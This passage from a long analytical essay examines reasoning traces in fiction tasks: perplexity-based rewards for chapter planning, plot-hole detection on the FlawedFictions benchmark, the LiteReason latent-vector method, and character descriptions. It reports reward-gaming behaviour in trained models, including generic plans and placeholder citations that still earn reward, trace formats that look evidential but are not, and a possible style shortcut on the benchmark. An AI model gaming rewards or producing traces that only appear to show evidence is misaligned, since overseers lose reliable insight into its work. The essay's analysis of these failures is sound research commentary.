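Here Δ is how much the plan raises a token's log-probability on average. The second form follows from the first because dividing one perplexity by another subtracts their exponents. Gurung and Lapata call the method VR-CLI (verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement).

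Suppose the perplexity of a chapter is 20.0 without the plan and 19.5 with it. The improvement is 0.5 / 20.0, or 2.5%, which raises the probability of a typical token only from 5.00% to 5.13%. But Δ is about 0.025 per token, which adds up to about 63 over a chapter of 2,500 tokens. The plan therefore makes the whole chapter about e⁶³ times more probable, which is more than 10²⁷.

The planner does not receive this percentage directly. A set of thresholds turns it into a reward:

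| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The plan in the example earns a reward of 1. The lowest threshold is generous because, in preliminary tests, plans from the untrained 7B model made the real chapters very slightly harder to predict on average (an improvement of −0.06%). If only large improvements had earned a reward, most groups of outputs would have received only zeros, which would have given GRPO no training signal.

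An improvement of 2% and one of 6% earn the same reward, so under GRPO the planner learns nothing from a group in which every plan passes the 2% threshold. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify the small gap between rewards of 0.9 and 1. If half of a group earns 0.9 and the other half 1, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 1.

The method assumes that a plan which makes the real chapter more predictable will also help the generator write a better chapter. This assumption has some merit because the planner cannot see the real chapter and there is no judge whose preferences it could learn to exploit. But the reward compares each plan with one author's chapter, so a good plan that takes the scene in another direction scores badly. The synopsis limits this problem by fixing the main events in advance. A plan may also lower the real chapter's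 perplexity for reasons that have little to do with the plot, and the follow-up work suggests that this happened.

### Which part of the output reaches the generator

Gurung and Lapata distinguish the trace from the answer it leads to, which in this task is the plan. Their formula for the improvement includes the plan but not the trace. The planner's prompt indicates where the trace ends and the plan begins. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, a follow-up study by Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), includes a version of this prompt. Under it, the model must write pairs of tagged statements, each with a citation of the form "source A says X" followed by "therefore" and a piece of reasoning. It must then finish with a detailed paragraph that begins "In summary:".

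The outputs published with the original study have the same layout. The follow-up reports that plans are around 100 tokens long, while the planner's reasoning averaged 832 tokens before training and 721 after. All of this suggests that the generator receives only the closing text.

If so, the several hundred tokens before "In summary:" can affect the reward only by influencing what the planner writes after them. The reward does not depend on whether a citation names a real source, whether a conclusion follows from it or whether the planner filled in the tags at all. Even R1-Zero earned part of its reward for using its tags properly. Yet GRPO gives every token of the output the same advantage, so when a plan scores well, training also reinforces whatever came before it.

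The reward is roughly a test of whether the plan is necessary, since it measures how much the generator's predictions improve with the plan compared to without it. There is no such comparison for the trace. That would require having the planner write a plan with no trace, or after a scrambled one, and checking whether the improvement fell. Gurung and Lapata's baseline without reasoning has neither a trace nor a plan, so their results show the combined effect of the two, and the plan may account for most or all of it.

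### What readers preferred

To test the finished planners, Gurung and Lapata had the generator write chapters and asked native English speakers who worked in creative writing to compare them in pairs. The annotators read the same story material as the model, then two versions of the next chapter, and took about half an hour for each comparison. They chose the better version overall and for plot, characters, creativity, development and language.

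The table gives the probability that annotators preferred the first method overall, excluding ties. The fine-tuned generator is a model trained to imitate the real chapters without using a plan.

| Comparison | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning over no reasoning | 76.5% | 52.9% |
| Trained reasoning over untrained reasoning | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| Untrained reasoning over no reasoning | 66.7% | 60.0% |
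| Trained reasoning over the fine-tuned generator | 90.0% | 94.1% |

The fine-tuned generator was a weak baseline because it fell into long repetitions. The other comparisons are more informative, but each rests on only 20 judgements, five chapters from each of the four test novels. The counts given here are calculated from the published win rates, which include ties. With the 7B model, trained reasoning beat no reasoning by 13 to 4 and untrained reasoning by 11 to 6, with 3 ties in each comparison. If the annotators had picked winners at random, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 6 about a third of the time. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that trained plans help the 7B generator, but weak evidence that readers notice the difference between trained and untrained reasoning.

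When annotators compared individual qualities, the 7B model's trained reasoning did best against no reasoning on creativity (81.2%) and language (80.0%). It was barely ahead on plot (52.9%) and slightly behind on characters (46.7%), which is also a little surprising because one would expect a plan to help most with these two. With the 3B model, annotators preferred the chapters from untrained reasoning to those from trained reasoning for both creativity and language.

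The annotators often disagreed with one another. Gurung and Lapata had three people judge the same 20 pairs, which compared no reasoning with untrained reasoning, and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It ranged from 0.06 for language to 0.22 for creativity, and was 0.21 for overall quality. These pairs were a hard case because the researchers expected the smallest differences there. Still, people agreed least about language, where the result was strong. In early tests, however, annotators always preferred the real chapters to the generated ones.

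Chapter length does not explain the preferences. With the 7B model, chapters from trained plans averaged 1,480 words, those written without reasoning 1,487, and those from untrained plans 1,568. Vocabulary was about equally varied in all three groups.

Gurung and Lapata also tested the assumption behind the reward. Over 60 judgements of 7B chapters, they found a rank correlation of 0.33 between the improvement in perplexity and the annotators' preferences (p = 0.01). The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. Its square is about 0.11, so the reward measure accounts for roughly a ninth of the variation in the rankings. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model only mildly towards plans that readers like. It presumably pushes even less towards sound traces, since the trace affects the reward only through the plan.

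The planners got better at what training rewarded. Before training, the average improvement with the 7B model ranged from −0.33% for historical fiction to 0.68% for science fiction. Training raised it in all four genres, to between 0.60% and 1.68%. Science fiction was again highest, but with four test novels, a genre's result may reflect just one or two books. Training also helped the 3B model, but in three of the four genres its plans still made the real chapters slightly harder to predict, which is consistent with its weaker results with readers.

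### Four outputs for one chapter

Gurung and Lapata published four complete outputs from two models, each before and after training. All four plan the same chapter of *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls* by Grady Hendrix, a novel about pregnant girls in a home for unwed mothers. A librarian has given one of the girls, Fern, a book called *How to Be a Groovy Witch*. In the chapter being planned, the girls cast a spell to transfer another girl Zinnia's constant vomiting to their doctor.

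| Model | Trace before "In summary:" | Text after it | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | Five headings and many unfilled tags | Clear account of the chapter | 1.50% | 0.9 |
| 7B, trained | Supplied facts under unfilled citations | Repetitive, runs on to the end of the novel | 2.58% | 1 |
| 3B, untrained | Readable notes and predictions | Clear, with added consequences | 0.24% | 0.5 |
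| 3B, trained | Nine tidy steps with filled-in citations | One long sentence listing the events | −0.06% | 0 |

The untrained 7B model began with sensible headings, such as Rose's scepticism and the casting of the spell. Under them it repeatedly copied the tags from its prompt without filling them in, with the word "reasoning" where its reasoning should have been. After "In summary:" the output suddenly became coherent. The girls gather an egg, a lemon and other ingredients, the egg turns black, they hide the bundle in the doctor's office, and they hear him being sick.

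The trace contains no facts beyond the headings, so the model cannot have worked out these events there. It must have taken them directly from the story material. The copied tags may have given the model extra computation, as filler did in the experiments on arithmetic and letter positions, but nobody tested that here.

An improvement of 1.50% is enough for a reward of 0.9. If this output had appeared in a group of sixteen whose other members each earned 0.5, its advantage would have been about 3.87. Training would then have made every token in the output more likely, including the empty tags.

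The trained 7B model filled in the template's reasoning tags but not its citations. The reasoning tags contain whole sentences about Fern's growing determination, the strict rules of the home and the contents of the book, but all six citations still read "Source A says X", the placeholder from the prompt. Each "therefore" links this placeholder to a fact that the model already had in its material, so nothing is inferred. Some real references, such as "(Chapter 9)", appear inside the reasoning tags. The supplied summaries use the same format, so the model probably copied these references along with the sentences around them.

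The plan that follows is even odder, with nine of its eleven sentences beginning "The chapter ends with". It mentions the spell, then jumps forward in time to a woman called Neva, who reunites with her daughter and finds closure, and it ends with a statement that readers have enjoyed the story. These events seem to come from the sketch of the whole novel and do not belong in chapter 10. The trained model's plan made the real chapter easier to predict, even though an editor would much prefer the untrained model's plan.

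Of the two 3B models' traces, the tidier one did worse. The untrained model's trace had no tags but considered what the spell might lead to, for example that Miss Wellwood, a strict figure at the home, would punish the girls. The trained model wrote nine numbered steps, each citing chapter 9. A reader who skimmed this trace would probably find it the most trustworthy of the four, but several of the citations are wrong. For example, it cites chapter 9 for the doctor's vomiting, which happens in the chapter the model was supposed to plan. The vomiting is in the supplied material, but the trace gives the wrong source for it.

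In these outputs, how a trace looks is a poor guide to whether the plan helps the generator. An almost empty trace preceded a useful plan, and a neat one with citations preceded a plan that did slightly more harm than good. The citation format makes a trace look like a record of evidence and inference, but the format came from the prompt, and a model can reproduce it without consulting any source.

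Four examples are too few to show how often this happens, and these four are not typical. The untrained 7B output scored well above that model's average in every genre. The 3B pair suggests that training made the plans worse, but the averages show a small gain. The two sizes are also hard to compare, because each planner had a generator of its own size. The untrained 7B model did not always leave its citations empty, either. In a step that Gurung and colleagues print from the same novel, it kept the words "Source A" and "says X" but added that the source was Rose's character sheet and quoted a description of Rose.

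There is better evidence that the planners restate supplied material. Gurung and Lapata measured the share of three-word sequences in the planners' reasoning that did not occur in the story material. After training, this share fell from 60.7% to 29.8% with the 7B model and from 62.2% to 48.8% with the 3B model. Overlap rose most with the character sheets in the 7B model and with the synopsis in the 3B model. The share of new sequences in the finished chapters hardly changed, at about 77% for the 7B model, so the copying did not carry over into the chapters.

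Copying from the character sheets gives the reader statements that are at least grounded in them. It may also help the planner by putting the relevant facts closer to where it writes the plan. But a trace that repeats its input shows little about how the model chose one development over another.

### Generic plans and a contrastive reward

Gurung and colleagues used the same reward in their follow-up study and saw problems similar to the repetitive ending about closure and satisfied readers. The planner tended to degenerate into general writing advice, such as the remark that the chapter is interesting. One output, for a chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, again contains the unfilled placeholder "Source A says X", and its plan states twice that the chapter ends with the reader eager to know what happens next.

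Advice of this kind can earn a reward if it makes any chapter of any novel a little easier to predict. The researchers therefore subtracted part of the improvement that the same plan brings to a chapter c′ chosen at random from another book:

$$R=I(x,y,a)-0.5\times I(x,c',a)$$

Suppose two plans each improve the prediction of the real chapter by 1.5%. A generic plan that also improves the prediction of the unrelated chapter by 1.4% receives a reward of 0.8. A specific plan that makes the unrelated chapter 0.2% harder to predict receives 1.6. All outputs in a group are scored against the same unrelated chapter, so none gains an advantage from being compared with a different one. The weight of 0.5 on the unrelated chapter reduces the reward for generic advice but does not remove it.

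The new reward made the text more varied, especially in the plans. The ratio of distinct words to all words roughly tripled in the plans, from 0.046 to 0.136, but rose only from 0.072 to 0.087 in the reasoning. One would expect this difference if the reward acts directly on the plan and affects the reasoning only through the plan.

For the same chapter of *The God of the Woods*, the planner trained with the new reward cited the synopsis for the fact that an officer tells Louise, a suspect, what a man called John Paul has said about her. After "therefore", it mostly repeated this fact and added that it would be a pivotal moment. A reader can now check the citation, which is an improvement, but the inference still adds little. The plan itself is much more specific. For instance, Louise answers the officer with sarcasm and worries about her brother.

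Gurung and colleagues wanted varied traces because they were about to shorten them by replacing written steps with latent reasoning, and generic advice would have been too easy to compress. In a new round of human comparisons, again with 20 for each pair of methods, annotators preferred the chapters from fully written, trained reasoning to those from the untrained model and from three methods of latent reasoning. The comparisons did not include a planner trained with the original reward, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the more specific plans.

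Other researchers have developed similar rewards for tasks without a checkable answer. *NOVER* (2025) needs only ordinary training examples with reference answers and uses the model itself to calculate a reward based on perplexity. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), NOVER ranks the outputs in a group by how well each trace helps predict the reference answer. A shorter trace earns extra credit only if it also improves the prediction.

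Also according to the survey, apparent gains from rewards of this general type may partly reflect shorter traces instead of better reasoning. This probably does not explain Gurung and Lapata's 7B results, because the planner's reasoning was about as long after training (796 words) as before (777 words).

Another method in the survey, Direct Reasoning Optimization, gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probability varies most from one trace to the next. This might suit novels, because much of a chapter consists of words such as "the" and "said", which are about equally predictable under any plan. VR-CLI gives these words as much weight as the ones that reveal what a character does.

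*OPERA* (2026) applies the idea to individual steps. It counts a step of self-reflection as productive only if the step contains one of a set of keywords and makes the reference response more probable. The size of the increase does not matter, which is meant to stop the model from exploiting small fluctuations, and each further reflection adds less to the reward. This calculation uses the text of the trace, whereas VR-CLI uses only the plan, so passages of empty tags would no longer earn credit just because a good plan followed them. But the reward still measures only whether a step helps to predict the reference text, and an invented detail or a false citation might do that too.

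## Finding plot holes with most of the trace removed

Unlike chapter planning, plot-hole detection has a right answer. A story either contains a planted contradiction or it doesn't, so software can score a model's answer without a judge or a reference chapter. Gurung and colleagues used both tasks in their work on latent reasoning, in which a model replaces some of its written steps with vectors. Their model detected plot holes about as accurately as one that wrote every step in words, while producing less than a third as much output.

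### How to plant a contradiction

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built the benchmark for this task, called FlawedFictions. They concentrate on continuity errors, which are statements that the rest of the story rules out. If F is the set of statements that hold in a story f, then a statement φ is a continuity error when

$$\mathrm{isTrue}(f,\,F\setminus\{\phi\})\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{isTrue}(f,\,\neg\phi)$$

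In words, a reader who set φ aside and believed everything else would conclude that φ is false. A fuller definition adds the reader's beliefs about the world, because many contradictions depend on common sense.

Suppose a story has a ferryman, Tomas, who has been deaf since childhood, and passengers call him across the river by swinging a lantern. Many paragraphs later, on a moonless night, the miller reaches the far bank without a light and shouts. Tomas gets up from his supper and rows over to fetch him. To see the problem, a reader has to remember that Tomas is deaf, notice that nothing has restored his hearing and that the miller had no lantern, and know that a deaf man would not hear a shout. Adding a sentence in which Tomas's dog tugs at his sleeve would repair the story.

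Comparing sentences two at a time doesn't work for such cases. Ahuja and colleagues tried it with a model trained to recognise contradictions between two sentences. The model reported an error in nearly every story, including those without one, and almost never pointed to the right lines.

Their procedure for planting an error would treat the ferryman's story like this:

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes, such as Tomas's deafness.
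2. It rates how much each fact matters to the later acts. The software keeps facts of middling importance, because negating a trivial fact changes nothing and negating a central one produces nonsense.
3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the whole story with one fact negated, so that Tomas can hear and passengers shout for him.
4. The software joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
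5. GPT-4o checks the altered lines five times, and the story survives if at least four checks find a contradiction.
6. At least three people judge the proposed error, and a majority must accept it.

The human judges accepted about 70% of the stories that reached them. The benchmark contains 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered originals. They are mostly old fairy tales, myths and legends, and average 731 words. A second set of 200 fairy tales averages 2,703 words, closer in length to a chapter than a novel.

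A model has to decide whether the story contains an error. In a harder version of the task, it must also quote the sentences that introduce the error and the earlier sentences that they contradict. It gets credit for a flawed story if it finds at least one correct sentence of each kind, and for a sound story if it reports no error. A program that always answered "no error" would therefore score 0.50 on both versions.

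### What longer reasoning did in 2025

The table shows some of the scores that Ahuja and colleagues published. "Located" is the score on the harder version.

| Model and setting | Accuracy, short stories | Located, short stories | Accuracy, longer stories | Located, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 0.71 | 0.65 | – | – |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| o1, high effort | 0.69 | 0.64 | – | – |
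| o3-mini, low effort | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| English undergraduates | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

Longer traces helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet but made no real difference to o1. The best result on short stories came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model.

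The reasoning of o3-mini grew from under 1,000 tokens at low effort to over 5,000 at high effort, several times the length of the story. The published precision and recall imply that on the longer stories it reported an error in about 14% of cases at low effort and 88% at high effort. The extra reasoning mostly made it more likely to report an error, and it rarely found the right one. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settle on a wrong suspicion and persist with it. There are also many possible suspicions, since a 50-sentence story has 1,225 pairs of sentences and a 200-sentence story has 19,900.

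Many of the false alarms that Ahuja and colleagues read were based on real lines from the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, reported a contradiction when a character who had said he would not try any suit more than once went on to try several suits. Both statements are in the story, but they do not contradict each other. Human reviewers also checked some alarms about the original stories, which were assumed to have no plot holes, and accepted 4 of 17 from o3-mini and 8 of 37 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ahuja and colleagues excluded the stories with accepted alarms from the final scores.

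All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The highest scores on the benchmark since then come from a small model that Gurung and colleagues trained specifically for it. Other researchers have studied the contradictions that models introduce into their own stories. *Lost in Stories* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a language model judge classifies these errors. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) adapts this method to much longer texts. Its judge lists errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, but checks each one against everything before it. Neither paper measures how well a model finds a planted error.

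### Vectors in place of sentences

Gurung and colleagues' method, LiteReason, lets a language model take a reasoning step without choosing a token. Ordinarily, the software uses a vector from the network's last layer, called the hidden state, to pick a token, then feeds that token's vector back into the network. Any other information in the hidden state is not passed on through this step. LiteReason adds a small stack of layers, the Reasoning Projector, that converts the hidden state directly into the next input vector.

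The model switches to this mode by writing a number from 1 to 5 between a pair of tags. The software then runs the projector that many times and returns to ordinary text. Because the tags are plain text, a prompt is enough to introduce them. The prompt describes them as a way to skip a sentence and recommends using them in the middle of the reasoning.

The projector has to learn to produce useful vectors before reinforcement learning begins. Gurung and colleagues sampled five traces for each training prompt from the untrained model and kept those that earned a positive reward. They replaced a random 10% or 25% of the sentences with tags, allowing about one vector for every five tokens removed, up to five vectors. They then froze the language model and trained the projector to produce vectors that made the remaining sentences more probable.

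A trace might have three sentences: Tomas is deaf, the miller had no lantern, so Tomas could not have known he was there. If tags replace the middle sentence, training favours vectors that make the last sentence likely. Those vectors might encode the missing lantern, but they might also just push the model towards the conclusion, because the training objective does not distinguish between the two. Some of the traces were also poor training examples. The untrained model was right only 57% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so many of the plot-hole traces that passed the filter must have reached the right answer by luck.

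Gurung and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Only written tokens received an advantage, including the tags and the number between them. If an output that used tags scored above its group's average, the model became more likely to write tags in similar places, so it learned when to switch in the same way that it learned any other wording. The reward did not train the projector. Because the language model's hidden states changed during training, the researchers updated the projector after every pass through the data, using the model's latest traces.

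### Results on plot holes and chapters

The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. For chapters, the score is the contrastive reward from the previous section. The token counts include vectors.

| Method | Plot-hole accuracy | Tokens | Chapter score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 57.3% | 400 | 0.067 | 832 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.7% | 115 | 0.666 | 721 |
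| LiteReason | 87.4% | 34 | 0.478 | 193 |
| LiteReason without projector updates | 85.5% | 8 | 0.560 | 622 |
| LiteReason's prompt, no projector | 87.6% | 261 | 0.449 | 983 |
| CoLaR | 53.7% | 226 | 0.118 | 218 |
| COCONUT | 50.7% | 268 | 0.083 | 362 |
| Soft Thinking | 57.4% | 361 | 0.013 | 967 |
| Mixture of Inputs | 58.1% | 402 | 0.045 | 829 |

The last four rows show earlier latent reasoning methods. COCONUT feeds the hidden state back into the network and trains the whole model to work with it, while CoLaR trains an extra component to predict compressed versions of the next steps. Soft Thinking and Mixture of Inputs need no training and feed in a blend of several likely tokens. None performed nearly as well as LiteReason on either task. Gurung and colleagues suggest that COCONUT and CoLaR depend more on the quality of the untrained model's traces, which was low here.

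Gurung and colleagues report that LiteReason shortens reasoning by 77 to 92% compared with the untrained model, but ordinary reinforcement learning, without vectors, had already shortened the plot-hole outputs by 71%. Compared with the model trained that way, LiteReason's outputs were 70% shorter on plot holes and 73% shorter on chapters. LiteReason was also faster when examples were run one at a time, taking 0.31 seconds per story instead of 0.97, and 1.84 seconds per chapter plan instead of 6.46.

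LiteReason kept 96% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on plot holes, but only 69% on chapters. The plot-hole test set was 15% of the benchmark, or about 62 stories, so each story is worth 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two methods. In the human comparisons described earlier, LiteReason's chapters came second to those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

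The saving was much smaller with a second model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its plot-hole accuracy from 33% to 65% with 1,079 tokens per story, while LiteReason reached 57% with 995. The untrained model's 33% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, perhaps because many of its outputs reached the length limit before giving an answer.

### Where the work went

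If a model does nearly as well with most of the words in its trace removed, the words may have contributed little, or the vectors may now serve the same function. Training may instead have taught the model to find plot holes while it reads the story, before it writes anything.

An experiment with a length penalty strongly suggests that models can find plot holes with little or no reasoning trace. Gurung and colleagues subtracted a small amount from the reward for every token. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this penalty reached 91.9% accuracy with about 17 tokens per story. That model had no projector, so it could not have replaced words with vectors. LiteReason with the penalty did best, at 93.5%, and used exactly six tokens for every story. Six tokens are about enough for the word "Yes" or "No" in the required box, with no room for tags, a number and a vector as well. The most accurate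 plot-hole detector in the study therefore appears to have used no reasoning trace, in either words or vectors.

The other variants are consistent with this. Their outputs ranged from 8 to 261 tokens, but the number of stories they got right differed by about two at most. Use of the tags also rose sharply early in training and often fell by the end. After training, the trace was almost unnecessary for this task, whether it was in words or in vectors. The words could still have mattered during training, when the model had to reach some right answers before GRPO could reinforce anything.

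A model may be able to notice a contradiction without writing a trace. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave models 25 pairs of short stories that differed in whether a later sentence contradicted an earlier passage. They trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states at that sentence. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the classifier separated coherent from incoherent stories 80% of the time. The model's own ratings did so 72% of the time, and those of Qwen3 8B, which wrote a trace first, did so 74% of the time. In some traces, the model also mistook harmless details for contradictions, finding it "a bit odd", for example, that a character exercised before and after his walks. The classifier had the advantage of being applied at the relevant sentence, and it may have detected surprise instead of incoherence. Even so,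 some of the relevant information is present before the trace begins, and training could teach a model to use it directly.

The six-token result may come from recognizing machine-written prose rather than reasoning about the plot. Every flawed story in FlawedFictions contains passages rewritten by GPT-4-turbo, while every sound story is an untouched original, so a model trained on the benchmark could learn to spot modern machine prose in an old tale. The difference in style is sometimes easy to notice. In one flawed story, an archaic account of Sir Launcelot includes the remark that his role was "a testament to his unmatched skills".

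Ahuja and colleagues considered a related worry, that models might recognise the unaltered originals, but doubted this had happened because models so often reported plot holes in them that weren't there. They also released a version of the benchmark in which the sound stories are machine-rewritten too, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on it as on the original version. But neither model had been trained on the task, so they had little opportunity to learn the shortcut. Gurung and colleagues trained and tested on the original version. Running their six-token model on the rewritten version would show how much of its 93.5% depends on style.

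The chapter results are harder to interpret. LiteReason scored lower than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the words it leaves out may have been useful. But the variant with no projector wrote 983 tokens and scored slightly lower than LiteReason with 193, so length alone does not explain the scores. Each variant was also trained separately and has its own habits and plans, so a difference between two of them may not come from the vectors.

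A better test would use one trained model, keep its written words, and swap its vectors for those from another book. If the plans stayed equally good, that would show the vectors contributed little. Gurung and colleagues did not run this test. Their closest experiment, on plot holes, removed the description of the tags from the trained model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 89.7%, but the output grew from 34 to 106 tokens, so the model may have used words in place of vectors.

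Such tests on other latent models have had mixed results. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models with COCONUT and swapped the vectors between multiple-choice questions. This lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy only from 71.3% to 69.9%, whereas swapping written traces lowered it from 75.2% to 37.3%. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that four systems for reasoning about images also kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one kind of uninformative replacement.

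Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found that the effect of removing the vectors depends on the task. In a small COCONUT model, removing them left accuracy at 98% on puzzles about chains of linked facts but cut it from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. They also warn that unchanged accuracy does not prove the vectors had no influence while present, because a network may have several routes to the same answer. Planning a chapter is not much like either task, and LiteReason mixes its vectors with words, so these results do not settle whether its vectors matter for chapters.

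### What is left to read

The sample steps that Gurung and colleagues print come from models that wrote their reasoning in words, so the prompts and token counts are the best guide to what text remains under LiteReason. For chapters, the prompt adds the tags to the planner's usual format of citations, conclusions and a closing plan. If the average of 193 tokens covers the whole output, as the plot-hole counts do, the plan of about 100 tokens takes up roughly half, leaving room for a few citations and tags. The plan cannot shrink much without lowering the reward, because the generator needs it in words.

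A tag shows where the model skipped something and how many vectors it used, but not what they contain. In the ferryman's case, a reader might see the statement that Tomas is deaf, then a tag with the number 3, then the verdict that the story contains an error. The reader could check the statement against the story but would have to guess whether the model had considered the lantern.

Translating the vectors into words does not reliably solve this problem. Aswal and colleagues matched hidden states to the nearest words in the vocabulary and recovered intermediate results of arithmetic problems. But they found similar patterns in comparison models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them, and the patterns did not consistently track performance. Decoding a vector as "lantern" would therefore be weak evidence that the lantern affected the verdict.

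The plot-hole prompt asks a model that answers "Yes" to quote the contradictory lines, which would let a reader check the verdict in seconds. The reward counted only the verdict, and a six-token output is too short to include a quotation. So training removed the part of the output most useful to a human editor. Gurung and colleagues scored only the yes-or-no answer, so it is unknown whether the trained model could still have found the lines.

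## Describing characters from whole novels: empty, built-in and supplied traces

The plot-hole detector stayed accurate even though its trace almost disappeared during training. *Think Before you Write* (Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller, 2026) compared traces more directly by having the same model describe characters from books with no reasoning, with its own reasoning, and with notes written by a separate model. The descriptions were less accurate with the model's own reasoning than with none.

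### The task and the books

The model receives a character's name and text from a book, and writes one paragraph about the character. Software then compares the paragraph with a description written by a person. Most of these descriptions come from BookWorm (Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller, 2024), a dataset that pairs 324 older books from Project Gutenberg with descriptions from study-guide websites such as SparkNotes. The books average about 98,000 words and the descriptions 89. A second dataset, CroSS, covers 126 novels from 2022 and 2023, which average 129,000 words, with descriptions averaging 295. The models were trained only on BookWorm and tested on CroSS to see whether the results carried over to other books.

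The reference description of Esther Summerson in *Bleak House* says she is selfless and nurturing, and a hesitant narrator who grows more confident. To describe that growth, a reader has to compare chapters from far apart in the book.

Papoudakis and colleagues tried five ways of giving the model a text of this length:

- **Keyword search** picks out passages that match the character's name, up to 32,000 tokens.
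- **Character mentions** uses software that also recognises pronouns and other references to the character, again up to 32,000 tokens.
- **Hierarchical** processing has the model write a description from each chunk of 16,000 tokens and then merge the descriptions.
- **Incremental** processing has the model revise a single description as it goes through the chunks in order.
- **Direct reading** gives the model the first 128,000 tokens at once, which leaves out the end of longer books.

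### Three traces for one model

Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning, wrote the descriptions. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe training their largest models with GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, then teaching them to answer directly as well. For a direct answer, the software puts an empty pair of thinking tags before the response. Qwen3-8B learned both modes by imitating the larger models, so GRPO shaped its reasoning only indirectly.

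With the empty trace, Qwen3-8B wrote the description straight after the empty tags. With the built-in trace, it first reasoned in its usual way, for an average of 270 tokens. With the supplied trace, the tags enclosed questions and answers about the character that a separate Qwen3-8B model had generated. Each item had a question, an explanation of one or two sentences, an answer of one to four words, and a label such as "relationship" or "event".

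In one item about the hero of Barbara Kingsolver's *Demon Copperhead*, the question is who becomes his foster father, the explanation describes a farmer who takes in foster children, and the answer is "Mr. Crickson". The separate model writes such items for each chunk of text, and software joins them into one trace. The trace resembles a reader's notes more than an argument because it contains no comparisons between chunks.

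### The built-in trace made descriptions worse

The main measure of accuracy, PRISMA, is a score from 0 to 100 that combines two checks. In the first, a language model splits the generated description into single facts, and a second model checks whether the reference supports each one. In the second, the facts come from the reference and are checked against the generated description. In the table, "untrained" means the separate model worked from a prompt alone, and "trained" means it had learned through GRPO. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the empty trace.

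| PRISMA score | Empty | Built-in | Supplied, untrained | Supplied, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookWorm, keyword search | 17.09 | 17.06 | 17.84 | 18.38* |
| BookWorm, character mentions | 19.11 | 18.59* | 18.63* | 19.49 |
| BookWorm, hierarchical | 19.99 | 19.74 | 19.82 | 18.94* |
| BookWorm, incremental | 17.64 | 16.03* | 16.80* | 16.59* |
| BookWorm, direct reading | 17.02 | 16.93 | 19.32* | 19.30* |
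| CroSS, character mentions | 23.13 | 22.26* | 21.88* | 22.63* |
| CroSS, direct reading | 22.22 | 18.08* | 23.72* | 23.78* |

The built-in trace scored lower than the empty one in all seven comparisons, and the difference was significant in four. The loss was negligible for keyword search and direct reading on BookWorm, but more than four points for direct reading on CroSS.

PRISMA measures agreement with the reference, and the reference leaves out most of what happens in a novel. The researchers therefore also checked each fact in the descriptions against passages from the book. The next table gives the percentage of facts that at least one passage supported.

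| Facts supported by the book | Empty | Built-in | Supplied, untrained | Supplied, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookWorm, keyword search | 58.58 | 58.44 | 59.96* | 59.90* |
| BookWorm, character mentions | 52.58 | 49.94* | 50.60* | 51.23* |
| BookWorm, hierarchical | 70.57 | 71.15 | 70.74 | 67.92* |
| BookWorm, incremental | 69.68 | 66.46* | 68.20* | 66.05* |
| BookWorm, direct reading | 69.29 | 67.17* | 71.55* | 70.51* |
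| CroSS, character mentions | 50.01 | 46.84* | 49.63 | 49.70 |
| CroSS, direct reading | 66.39 | 66.98 | 68.57* | 68.09* |

The built-in trace significantly lowered this figure in four of the seven comparisons and never significantly raised it. It also made the wording less like the reference's in all seven. For Qwen3-8B, then, reasoning before describing a character had no clear benefit and often made the description worse.

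Individual verdicts behind these averages can be wrong. Papoudakis and colleagues report the verdicts on two descriptions of John Montraville, the seducer in the early American novel *Charlotte Temple*. PRISMA rejected the statement that he is a lieutenant, although the novel says so outright, because the reference only calls him an officer. It also accepted the statement that he married Julia Franklin, who does not appear in the reference. The averages are more trustworthy because they cover many characters and four runs of the model.

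### Possible reasons for the loss

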